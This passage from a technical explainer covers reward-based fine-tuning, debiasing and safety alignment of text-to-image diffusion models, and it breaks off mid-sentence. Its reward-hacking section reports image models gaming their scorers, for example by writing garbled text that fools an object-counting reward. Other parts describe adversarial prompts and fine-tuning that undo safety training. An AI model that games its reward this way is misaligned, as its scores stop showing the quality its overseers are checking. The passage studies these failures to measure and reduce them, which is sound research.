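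To correct a gender skew, the developer sets the target for "doctor" to the old output for a mixture of "doctor" and a suitable amount of "female" or "male". The first sum can include dozens of professions, each with its own mixture, and the formula edits them all at once. But changing one profession also shifts similar professions, and nobody can calculate the right mixtures in advance. The procedure therefore generates test images, measures the skew, adjusts the mixtures and solves again. Professions that have reached the desired gender balance move to the preserved list.

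The finished model needs no extra software or computation, which suits open-weight releases, but every user gets the same target. The model also receives the same edited input for "doctor" every time, so the balance depends on how the starting noise affects each picture. Changing the guidance strength could upset that balance, as it did for the fine-tuned model that Kim and colleagues tested.

### How the methods handle difficult prompts

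Some entries in this table follow from how the methods work and still need testing.

| Prompt | Rewriting | Fair Diffusion and Embedding Arithmetic | FairImagen | Unified Concept Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a group ("a female mechanic") | Fine if the rewriter leaves it alone | Would often push against the prompt unless the software skips it | May weaken the stated group | Can preserve it if the developer lists it |
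| Historical or factual | Needs a rewriter that considers the context | Needs a separate check | Mostly kept men in the prompts tested | Would probably edit "doctor" in any century |
| Several attributes | Easy to write, but traits can spread between people | Combined directions work, less well for nurses | Small gain on race, and less consistent backgrounds | Possible, but harder to balance |
| Profession not listed in advance | Works for any profession | Fair Diffusion needs a table entry, while Embedding Arithmetic worked on four new professions | Works without a list | Changes mainly similar professions |

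A language model is the best tool for the first two rows, because it can detect whether a prompt leaves a person's gender or race open. A service could use it only to decide when a correction is needed, then make the correction with Embedding Arithmetic, which seems to change the rest of the picture less than rewriting the prompt does. This wouldn't help people who run an open-weight model without the extra software, because an edit to the weights is the only one of these corrections that comes with the model.

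### Equal shares, real shares or the user's choice?

Most of these methods can produce a range of mixes, so somebody has to choose one.

The best argument for equal shares is that pictures influence what people consider normal. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that showing women and men in jobs where they are rare could encourage young people to follow their interests. They also see a case for temporarily overrepresenting a group. Equal shares need no statistics, but their size depends on the number of groups. Sambandham and Schön use four racial categories, Fu and colleagues use five, and the FairFace dataset has seven. The "equal" share of white people is therefore 25, 20 or 14 percent, respectively.

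Matching real shares makes more sense when a picture is supposed to inform, as in an article about today's pilots, and using published figures gives the developer less room to impose a view. But small groups will often be missing from small sets of pictures. If 9 percent of pilots are women, as in the United States, a user who asks for four pictures of pilots will see no women about 69 percent of the time.

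Friedrich and colleagues don't recommend any proportion and would leave that decision to users and society. The mix can then depend on what the picture is for. But users can also choose to make a skew worse, and a default is still needed because many people will never change the setting.

OpenAI's stated goal has changed. In 2022, it wanted DALL·E 2 to reflect the world's population. In 2023, it conceded that DALL·E 3's defaults might not match any specific culture or region. By 2025, it said that its data didn't imply a single correct balance and that it eventually wanted images to suit each user's location. Location is a convenient but crude guide, because a teacher in Norway preparing a lesson about Brazil needs pictures of Brazilians.

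## How is a diffusion model trained on a reward?

Reward-based fine-tuning starts from a trained model, scores the images it makes, and adjusts the weights so that later images score higher. The score can come from a simple rule, such as whether an image contains the requested number of giraffes, or from a reward model, which is a network that scores images.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used reward model. Annotators ranked several images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave about 137,000 pairs of a preferred image $x^+$ and a rejected one $x^-$. The network's score $f$ for an image with prompt $c$ comes from minimizing

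$$L=-\log\sigma\big(f(c,x^+)-f(c,x^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred image scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. On new pairs, ImageReward picked the image that people preferred 65 percent of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

The score applies to the finished picture, but the model makes that picture in dozens of steps. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each step as a decision. Their method, DDPO, uses four terms from reinforcement learning:

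- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy latent.
- The action is the slightly cleaner latent that comes next.
- The policy gives the probability of each possible action. Here it is the denoiser together with the sampling software, which adds a little fresh noise at each step.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the finished picture's score.

This division makes the mathematics manageable. Nobody can easily calculate how likely a model is to produce a particular finished picture, but each single step follows a bell curve centered on a value that the denoiser determines. The policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$, is

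$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $x_0$ is the finished picture and $r$ is its score. Each gradient inside the sum points towards weights that would make the step just taken more likely. Suppose the curve for one entry of the latent was centered on 0.5 and the random draw landed on 0.7. The update moves the center towards 0.7 if the picture scores well and away from 0.7 if it scores badly. In practice, the software first subtracts the average score for the prompt, so below-average pictures count as bad.

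Every step gets the same credit, including steps that made the picture worse, so the method needs many pictures to average out the errors. Black and colleagues generated 256 per round.

In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the description's similarity to the prompt. The original model had never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from. Training on easier prompts helped it with this one too. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoonish or artistic, although nobody had asked for that style.

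### The drift penalty

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{0}),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when two models produce the same mix of pictures and grows as they move apart. Because it's hard to calculate for finished pictures, DPOK adds up the divergences of the individual steps, a total that is never smaller. For two bell curves of equal width $s$, the divergence is the squared distance between their centers divided by $2s^2$. Moving a center from 0.5 to 0.6 with a width of 0.1 costs 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5.

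The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for pictures similar to those it learned from, and training can lead the diffusion model to produce pictures unlike them. When Fan and colleagues trained on the single prompt "a green colored rabbit" without the penalty, some rabbits had garish colors and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, the pictures scored well on both ImageReward and a separate measure of beauty. Training with the penalty on 104 prompts also raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55 without lowering the beauty score.

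The penalty also determines what the ideal result would be. If it applies to finished pictures, the best possible model is

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 10 percent of a model's pictures are explicit and score 1 point lower than the rest. With $\beta=0.5$, the ideal model would still make explicit pictures about 1.5 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.25$, the figure would be 0.2 percent.

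If training penalizes the model for departing from the original model, pictures with equal scores keep their original proportions relative to each other. A reward unrelated to gender would therefore leave a skew of 80 percent male dentists unchanged. Without the penalty, the objective does not favor variety, because a model that makes the same top-scoring picture every time does as well as any other.

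### Passing the gradient back through sampling

DDPO uses only the score. But many scorers are neural networks, so software can also calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, then work back through the decoder and the denoising steps to find how the weights should change. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) call their version of this method DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. When trained to raise a beauty score, it learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

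Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps takes a lot of memory or recomputation, and the gradient can grow out of control. DRaFT worked better when it backpropagated through only the last few steps, and using just the last step gave the most reward for a given amount of computation.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops at a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps, by which stage ImageReward's scores usually separate good pictures from bad. It estimates the finished picture directly from that point, scores the estimate, and passes the gradient back through that one step. ReFL also adds the ordinary training loss to limit drift. Xu and colleagues found that always using the last step made training unstable. This contradicts the DRaFT result, possibly because the training set-ups differ.

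These methods can't directly use a reward without a gradient, such as a person's yes-or-no judgment or a rule that counts objects. According to Lamba and colleagues, some researchers train a network to approximate such a reward.

### Learning from pairs of images

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the formula for the ideal model can be solved for the reward, which then depends on $Z$ and on how much more likely a picture is under the new model than under the original. Putting this expression into the loss for preference pairs cancels $Z$, so the loss contains only the two models.

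Diffusion-DPO replaces the unknown picture probabilities with denoising errors. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the squared error when the model in training estimates the noise added to picture $x$, and $e_0(x)$ the original model's error. In the form given by *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma(-\kappa\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\big[e_\theta(x^+)-e_0(x^+)\big]-\big[e_\theta(x^-)-e_0(x^-)\big].$$

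The factor $\kappa$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Suppose the original model's error is 0.50 on both pictures, and training changes it to 0.48 on the preferred one and 0.53 on the rejected one. Then $\Delta$ = −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05. With $\kappa=20$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so it can also fall when the model gets worse at both pictures, as long as the error rises more on the rejected one.

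Lai and colleagues point out that the method takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning because it needs no new images during training. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that it raised SDXL's ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76 on one set of prompts and left the aesthetic score at 5.99.

However, the model learns only from mistakes that appear in the pairs. *Linear-DPO* (2026) notes that the standard dataset, Pick-a-Pic v2, has 851,293 image pairs made by early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. A newer model may fail in ways those images don't show.

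### Group-relative optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first developed for language models, is now a common choice for image models too. It makes several pictures from the same prompt and compares their scores. Each picture's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose four pictures of one prompt score 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.122.

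| Picture | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | Makes its denoising steps less likely |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | Makes its denoising steps less likely |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Makes its denoising steps more likely, with twice the force |

The update maximizes the average, over all pictures and steps, of

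$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

usually minus a drift penalty. The ratio $\rho$ is the probability of a step under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the picture. Clipping limits how much the model can learn from one batch. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, picture 4 stops contributing to a step once that step is 1.2 times as likely as before, and pictures 1 and 2 stop at 0.8 times. Image models can need much tighter limits, and Black and colleagues used 0.0001 for the same kind of clipping in DDPO.

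Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. GRPO can therefore make large updates to the model based on tiny, perhaps meaningless differences. If all four scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture, which leaves no choices to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds fresh noise at each step and adjusts the velocity so that, in theory, the distribution of latents at every noise level stays the same. Too little noise slows learning, and too much ruins the pictures. Training uses 10 steps per picture instead of 40, which makes it more than four times faster, but the finished model still uses 40.

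Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval, a test of object counts, colors and positions. A separate training run raised the model's accuracy at writing text in pictures from 59 to 92 percent.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to both diffusion and flow-matching models. It starts all pictures for a prompt from the same noise, because different starting noise led to reward hacking in the paper's video experiments. The paper also compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using Human Preference Score (HPS), a version of CLIP trained on people's choices, as the reward. The score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.357 with ReFL, 0.297 with DDPO and 0.241 with a version of DPO that makes new pictures during training. These figures measure how much each method raises the score it trains on, which may not match how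 good the pictures are.

| Method | Learns from | New pictures during training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO and DPOK | Any score | Yes | Slow |
| DRaFT and ReFL | A score with a gradient | Yes | Can't directly use rules or yes-or-no judgments |
| Diffusion-DPO | Preferred and rejected pictures | No | Limited to mistakes in the pairs |
| GRPO | Any score | Yes, several per prompt | Can exaggerate small differences in score |

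### Reward hacking

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores going up while people judge the pictures to be worse. Black and colleagues trained a model to draw a given number of animals, but writing in the pictures could fool the vision-language model that scored them. The image model learned to write something like the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". In another test, they rewarded pictures that were hard to compress, and the model ended up producing noise.

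Preference scores can have similar effects. Xue and colleagues found that training only on HPS tended to give pictures an unnatural, "oily" look. This training raised FLUX's HPS from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered its GenEval accuracy from 66 to 56 percent. When they added a second reward for CLIP similarity to the prompt, HPS reached only 0.343, but GenEval accuracy rose to 69 percent.

A model can also lose variety during training. A model trained with DRaFT made better animal pictures at first but eventually made nearly identical ones. The Flow-GRPO experiments in this table show how much the drift penalty helps. The quality and preference columns are automatic scores on a general set of prompts.

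| Training reward | Drift penalty | Score on the trained task | Image quality (DeQA) | Preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects and positions | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects and positions | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, a preference model | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
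| PickScore, a preference model | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For the first two rewards, the penalty preserved quality with almost no loss in task performance. For PickScore, the scores looked fine with or without the penalty, but without it the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave almost the same result. Averages of single-picture scores don't measure this loss of variety.

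Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is necessary. Black and colleagues left it out, citing evidence from language models that it may do no more than stopping early. They instead chose the last version of the model before the pictures deteriorated. Xue and colleagues omit the penalty by default because they noticed little difference. Liu and colleagues found that it isn't equivalent to stopping early, because the penalized model, when trained for longer, reached the same reward and produced better pictures. Liu and colleagues' side-by-side results are the stronger evidence, at least for rewards that measure one narrow skill. But the penalty also slows training and limits exploration, as *GARDO* (2025) points out.

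Other remedies change the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs. HPS scored the clean picture higher 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, and ImageReward 68 percent, counting ties as half. The researchers then adapted a vision-language model to detect defects, using about 200 example pictures, and it reached 80 percent. Adding it to HPS as a second reward raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55. The model they trained, Janus-Pro, isn't a diffusion model, but the weakness they found is in the scorers.

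To preserve variety, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) varies the prompts, filters out pictures with outlying scores, and rewards differences within each group. This increased variety by 4 to 81 percent, depending on the test, without changing how well the pictures matched the task. None of these remedies is complete, and *PAST* (2026) still describes reward hacking as unresolved.

### What a safety or fairness reward needs

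To use a reward for safety, a developer needs either a score that software can compute from the pictures or pairs of pictures in which the rejected one is unsafe. A model trained on a score learns only what the scorer can detect. The 2022 Stable Diffusion checker, for example, has no concept for violence, so using it as a reward would do little to reduce violent pictures. It also tends to miss explicit details in busy scenes, so training might teach the model to make such pictures. This would look like an improvement in a test that used the same checker, so developers need to test the model with a different classifier or human reviewers.

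The choice of training prompts also matters because, with a yes-or-no safety score, GRPO learns only from prompts that produce both safe and unsafe pictures in the same group. In the repeated runs in *No Safe Dose*, fewer than half of the prompts produced both.

A reward for demographic balance has to score a whole group of pictures together. Even a reward unrelated to demographics could worsen a skew by reducing variety. If the model starts drawing almost the same dentist every time, a mix of 80 percent men can become 100 percent men, and the average score per picture may still go up.

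## Can a reward teach a model to avoid explicit content?

Many rewards for image models give higher scores to pictures that match the prompt. If a user asks for a nude, an explicit picture matches better than one of a clothed person, so training on such prompts with these rewards would make the model better at making explicit pictures. Leaving these prompts out avoids that, but the model then never learns a different response to them.

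Penalizing explicit content isn't enough, because a useful method also has to teach the model what to draw instead. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on explicit prompts with the CLIP score multiplied by −1, so that images that matched the prompt least earned the highest reward. The average unsafe score on nudity prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the model had learned to make blurred, structureless pictures, even for harmless prompts.

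### AlignGuard

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, uses pairs of images to teach a model to avoid harmful content. A language model writes prompts about 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including sexual content, violence and hate. It then rewrites each prompt to remove the harm and keep the rest of the scene. The image model being trained generates an image from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs without human labeling, of which 15,690 were used for training.

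The loss applies DPO twice to each pair:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}(x_s,x_u,p_u)+L_{\text{DPO}}(x_s,x_u,p_s).$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_u$ are the safe and unsafe pictures, and $p_s$ and $p_u$ are their prompts. Both terms prefer the safe picture. The first term teaches the model to respond to the unsafe prompt with the safe picture, which weakens the link between prompts and pictures. The second term counteracts this by training on the safe prompt, which matches the safe picture. Without the second term, the unsafe rate was 16 percent instead of 7. When the preferred picture was a plain black image, like a refusal, the rate was 21 percent and image quality fell sharply.

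Liu and colleagues train a separate specialist for each category. Each specialist is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of changes to the model's weights. To merge the specialists, they run 100 unsafe prompts through each one and record which has the strongest activation at each neuron for each prompt. If the violence specialist has the strongest activation at a neuron for 60 of the prompts, the merged LoRA copies that neuron from that specialist.

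A single LoRA trained on all the data had unsafe rates of 16 to 22 percent, depending on the category, compared with 4 to 9 percent for the merged one. On sexual prompts, merging reduced the rate from 54 percent without protection to 7 percent. The hate specialist had a lower unsafe rate on sexual prompts (11 percent) than the sexual specialist (16 percent), so the specialists' effects are less separate than the merging method assumes.

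The table shows unsafe rates in percent, according to Q16 and NudeNet. The last two columns use prompts written by people.

| Model | AlignGuard's test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51 | 36 | 52 |
| With Safe Latent Diffusion | 27 | 19 | 30 |
| With Erased Stable Diffusion | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| With Unified Concept Editing | 33 | 30 | 38 |
| With AlignGuard | 7 | 11 | 16 |
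| SDXL | 49 | 31 | 47 |
| With AlignGuard | 9 | 8 | 11 |

The older methods used only the seven category names, because erasing all 723 concepts ruined the pictures that two of these methods produced. AlignGuard also resisted adversarial prompts from four published attack methods, with an unsafe rate of 7 to 12 percent, compared with 43 to 67 percent for the unprotected model. It's unclear whether the attacks were tailored to the protected model, which would be a harder test.

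A later experiment found a much smaller benefit. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* retrained the method on new data, and the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on I2P fell from 38.0 to 32.6 percent. This may be partly because the new training pictures came from FLUX.1 instead of the model being trained, and DPO may work better on a model's own mistakes. Researchers also tend to tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. Still, the original drop from 36 to 11 percent may be close to a best case.

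### SafeDiffusion-R1

Kumar and colleagues keep a reward for matching text but change the text that the picture has to match. They use the encoders from HPS, the preference model based on CLIP, to embed five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three explicit ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the safe direction $v$. The reward for a picture with embedding $x$ is

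$$r=\begin{cases}x\cdot\dfrac{z+\alpha v}{\lVert z+\alpha v\rVert}&\text{if }z\cdot v<0,\\[6pt] x\cdot z&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the prompt's embedding, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls how far the embedding moves. A prompt counts as unsafe if $z\cdot v$ is negative.

Suppose that $v$ is (1, 0) and an explicit prompt has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8). Adding half of $v$ and scaling back to length 1 gives about (−0.12, 0.99). Three possible pictures would then score as follows:

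| Picture | Embedding | Score with original prompt | Score with shifted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, as requested | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Same scene, clothed | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated wholesome scene | (1, 0) | −0.60 | −0.12 |

The clothed version now scores highest, so GRPO makes it more likely. The shift affects only the score. The image model still gets the user's original prompt during and after training, so the finished model needs no extra software.

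The training prompts were about 1,900 requests for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones about object counts, colors and positions. The paper's headline results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 combine two versions of the trained model, which the table separates:

| Measure | Original model | Main version | Version without safe phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P pictures that Q16 flagged | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
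| NudeNet detections on I2P | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Breasts, genitals and buttocks only | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| GenEval accuracy | 42.08% | 47.83% | – |

The 15 detections and the 18.07 percent cited in the abstract come from different versions. But NudeNet also counts feet, bellies and armpits, and without those the two versions are almost equal. Both removed nearly all the nudity.

The main version also made fewer violent pictures (17.3 percent, down from 46.3), although its unsafe training prompts covered only nudity. A likely reason is that its safe phrases also mention violence, gore and weapons. The version without safe phrases improved much less on violence.

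The harmless training prompts closely resemble the GenEval test, which makes the gain on it less impressive. Training on nudity prompts alone gave an accuracy of 44.12 percent, so safety training at least did not reduce GenEval accuracy.

FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, also got worse, rising from 37.35 to 52.28 (lower is better). Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to training on generated pictures. It could also reflect a narrower style, since training on HPS gave pictures an oily look in the DanceGRPO experiments. The method is also sensitive to the choice of phrases. A variant with more diverse safe phrases scored only 10.8 percent on GenEval. Kumar and colleagues didn't test the method on adversarial prompts from published attacks.

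### Steering the picture during generation

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the image model unchanged and train a small network to steer it. At every fifth step out of 50, the software estimates what the finished latent will be, and a small classifier rates how unsafe it is. The steering network combines this rating with statistics about the latent and a memory of earlier steps, then chooses a strength $a$ between 0 and 1. The software changes the noise estimate to

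$$\tilde\epsilon=\hat\epsilon-\kappa\,a\,d,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the usual estimate with guidance, $\kappa$ is 3 and $d$ is the unsafe direction. To find $d$, the software calculates how far the prompt moves each entry from the empty-prompt estimate, and how far a description of unsafe content moves it. If both move the entry the same way, $d$ is the smaller movement. Otherwise it is zero, as it is when the unsafe movement is negligible.

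In the earlier guidance example, an entry was 0.2 for the empty prompt, 0.5 for the user's prompt and 0.6 for the unwanted content. The movements are 0.3 and 0.4, so $d$ is 0.3. At half strength, the entry falls from 1.7 to 1.7 − 3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.25.

The formula limits how much the network can weaken a prompt's influence. The experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 use a guidance strength of 7.5, and the correction can subtract at most 3 times the prompt's movement. Even with the largest correction, the picture still moves towards an explicit prompt with a guidance strength of at least 4.5. This may be why many unsafe prompts still work.

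The steering network receives a reward whenever the unsafe rating falls and a penalty for intervening or departing from the original picture. At the end, it gains points for beauty and for matching the prompt, and loses points if the finished picture is unsafe. Safety can still conflict with matching the prompt, but it has twice the weight. Without the ratings during generation, the unsafe rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 19 to 31 percent.

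The reward and the paper's main test both use NudeNet and an OpenAI moderation tool. The table instead shows unsafe rates in percent measured with Q16, which was not used in training. SAFREE is an earlier method that needs no training.

| Model and prompts | No protection | SAFREE | Steering network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, I2P | 43 | 23 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 51 | 22 | 18 |
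| Stable Diffusion 3, I2P | 45 | 22 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, adversarial | 53 | 21 | 18 |

The steering network more than halves the unsafe rate, but it beats SAFREE by at most 4 percentage points. Han and Lee report that this lead is statistically significant. But the paper gives the method's unsafe rate as 21 percent in one table and 19 percent in another for what appears to be the same test, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

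The steering network's lead is much larger against attackers who tamper with the latent partway through generation. In one such test, its unsafe rate was 33 percent, compared with 68 percent for SAFREE. But anyone who can alter the latent probably controls the software and could switch the network off.

### Should the boundary depend on the user?

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* adjusts the safety boundary to each user, whereas the methods so far set the same one for everyone. The researchers simulated 1,000 users of different ages, genders, religions and health conditions, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer which of seven categories of content each would ban or allow. They then trained on 44,100 preference pairs with a DPO loss. For a violent prompt, the preferred picture is the safe one if the user bans violence and the violent one if the user allows it. A small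 added network feeds the user's profile into the denoiser.

With SDXL, the unsafe rate on the paper's own test prompts was 58 percent without protection, 39 percent for the most permissive of five sample profiles and 9.6 percent for the strictest, that of a five-year-old girl. GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether each picture left out what the user had banned and kept what the user allowed. It passed 68 percent of the pictures, compared with 57 percent for the best alternative, SafetyDPO combined with a language model that rewrote prompts. For users who weren't in the training data, the pass rate was 65 percent.

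The argument for personalization is that no single threshold suits everyone. A medical teacher may need anatomical pictures that a parent wouldn't want a small child to see. But the results for the child are not reassuring. A broader classifier flagged 35 percent of the pictures generated for the strictest profile when the prompts involved harmful concepts absent from training, compared with 12 percent for concepts included in training.

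Guessing people's limits from their religion or mental health can also lead to stereotyping, and it requires a service to hold sensitive information. The paper acknowledges the risk of stereotyping and recommends that users choose their own settings. Its results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 support that recommendation. The pass rate was 51 percent with only a list of banned and allowed categories, 38 percent with only the personal profile, and 64 percent with both.

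A user's tolerance is also irrelevant to harm to other people. The researchers propose a minimum standard for everyone that covers objectively harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material. It should also cover explicit pictures of real people who haven't consented. Beyond that minimum, it seems reasonable to let adults choose whether to see artistic nudity, as long as the service can tell adults from children.

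### Old models and uncertain measurements

Unsafe rates from different papers aren't comparable. On I2P, unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a rate of 36 percent in one paper and 38 percent in another, while the very similar version 1.4 has 48.9 percent in a third. AlignGuard's 11 percent therefore doesn't show that it is better than SafeDiffusion-R1, which has 18 percent. Kumar and colleagues do compare the two, and report 19.82 percent for AlignGuard. But that figure is lower than every category result they list for AlignGuard, so it can't be their average.

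AlignGuard learns from pairs instead of a classifier's score, so it has no scorer to exploit. The classifiers add more uncertainty. SafeDiffusion-R1's reward and Q16 both build on CLIP and may make the same errors, although NudeNet gives a separate check on nudity. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) considered Q16 too unreliable and replaced it with LlavaGuard. LlavaGuard and NudeNet together agreed well with three human annotators on 250 pictures (average F1 of 0.87).

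The models are also old, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 dating from 2022, SDXL from 2023 and Stable Diffusion 3 from 2024. DPO and GRPO work on newer models with other rewards, so safety training probably would too. But newer models follow prompts more closely, which could make them harder to redirect.

### What happens to harmless prompts?

Liu and colleagues report that AlignGuard did little damage to harmless pictures. On everyday captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID rose from 69.77 to 70.96 and its CLIP score fell from 33.52 to 32.32. SDXL's FID rose more, from 68.90 to 75.20.

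FID and CLIP score can miss serious errors. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) checked several safety methods with TIFA, a test made up of questions about the objects, counts, colors and relationships in each picture. One method, DES, improved FID and lowered the CLIP score only from 26.5 to 25.5, but its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, with the largest drop on prompts about food. AdvUnlearn's TIFA score was only 63.1.

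The researchers traced the errors to the text encoder, which both methods retrain. Safety training had moved the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together and changed which prompts were neighbors. When Yousaf and colleagues added two terms to DES's loss to preserve the original arrangement, the TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and attacks succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time.

AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 train the denoiser, so they may not cause the same errors. But AlignGuard's CLIP score fell by about as much as DES's, and its paper has no test like TIFA that could reveal hidden damage. SafeDiffusion-R1's GenEval results are better evidence because GenEval checks objects and colors directly. Neither paper gives separate results for harmless prompts that are close to explicit content, such as medical illustrations, breastfeeding or swimwear. A model that has learned to add clothes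 seems most likely to make mistakes on these prompts.

### Does the protection survive fine-tuning?

Alam and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on harmless pictures and found that many, including models with erased concepts, became unsafe again. The fine-tuned models still made good pictures, so a developer might not notice the change. For most of the stronger safety methods, fine-tuning with LoRA did less damage than changing all the weights.

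*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning partly reversed safety edits in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. In one comparison, 12 of 43 pictures that had counted as safe after the edit no longer did after fine-tuning.

The papers on AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 don't test whether reward training lasts longer than erasure. It might, because it covers many prompts, but it also makes only small changes to the weights. SafeDiffusion-R1 trains about 2.4 million parameters, less than 0.3 percent of the model. Liu and colleagues recommend merging the safety LoRA into the weights before release so that users can't simply remove it. This works only if the developer never publishes the unprotected weights, and users can still download the original Stable Diffusion models used in these experiments.

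### Use in released models

All four methods come mainly from university researchers, and none of their papers names a laboratory that has used the method in a released model. Laboratories may use safety rewards without publishing the details.

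## Can a reward make a model's images fairer?

A reward for demographic balance has to score a set of images together, because one that scores portraits individually either favors one demographic group or does nothing. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues tried a single-portrait reward as a baseline in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). They scored each portrait on how male and how female it looked, and rewarded both. The two scores always add up to 1, so any gain on one was an equal loss on the other, and training left the model's weights unchanged.

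Scoring a group raises another problem, because training needs to know which images to make more likely. If 12 of 16 portraits show light-skinned people, the group scores badly, but the other four portraits are what the developer wants more of. Researchers have divided the credit in several ways:

| Method | What it scores | How each image gets its share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | How far a batch is from a target distribution | Each face gets a target group |
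| Shared score | The spread of skin tones over 16 images | All 16 images get the same score |
| Fair-GRPO | The number of images in each group | Images from rare groups get more |
| MultiMaxPO | The best example of each group | Images get credit for what they add to the set |

### A target for each face

Shen and colleagues start by generating a batch of images from one prompt, 24 in their gender experiment. A classifier estimates how likely each face is to be a woman's. The software then draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution and assigns them to the faces with the least total change, which is an optimal transport problem. With two genders, the "woman" labels go to the faces rated most likely to be women's. Averaging over all possible draws gives each face a most likely label and a confidence in that label.

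The loss counts only labels whose confidence reaches a threshold $C$, which was 0.8 for gender:

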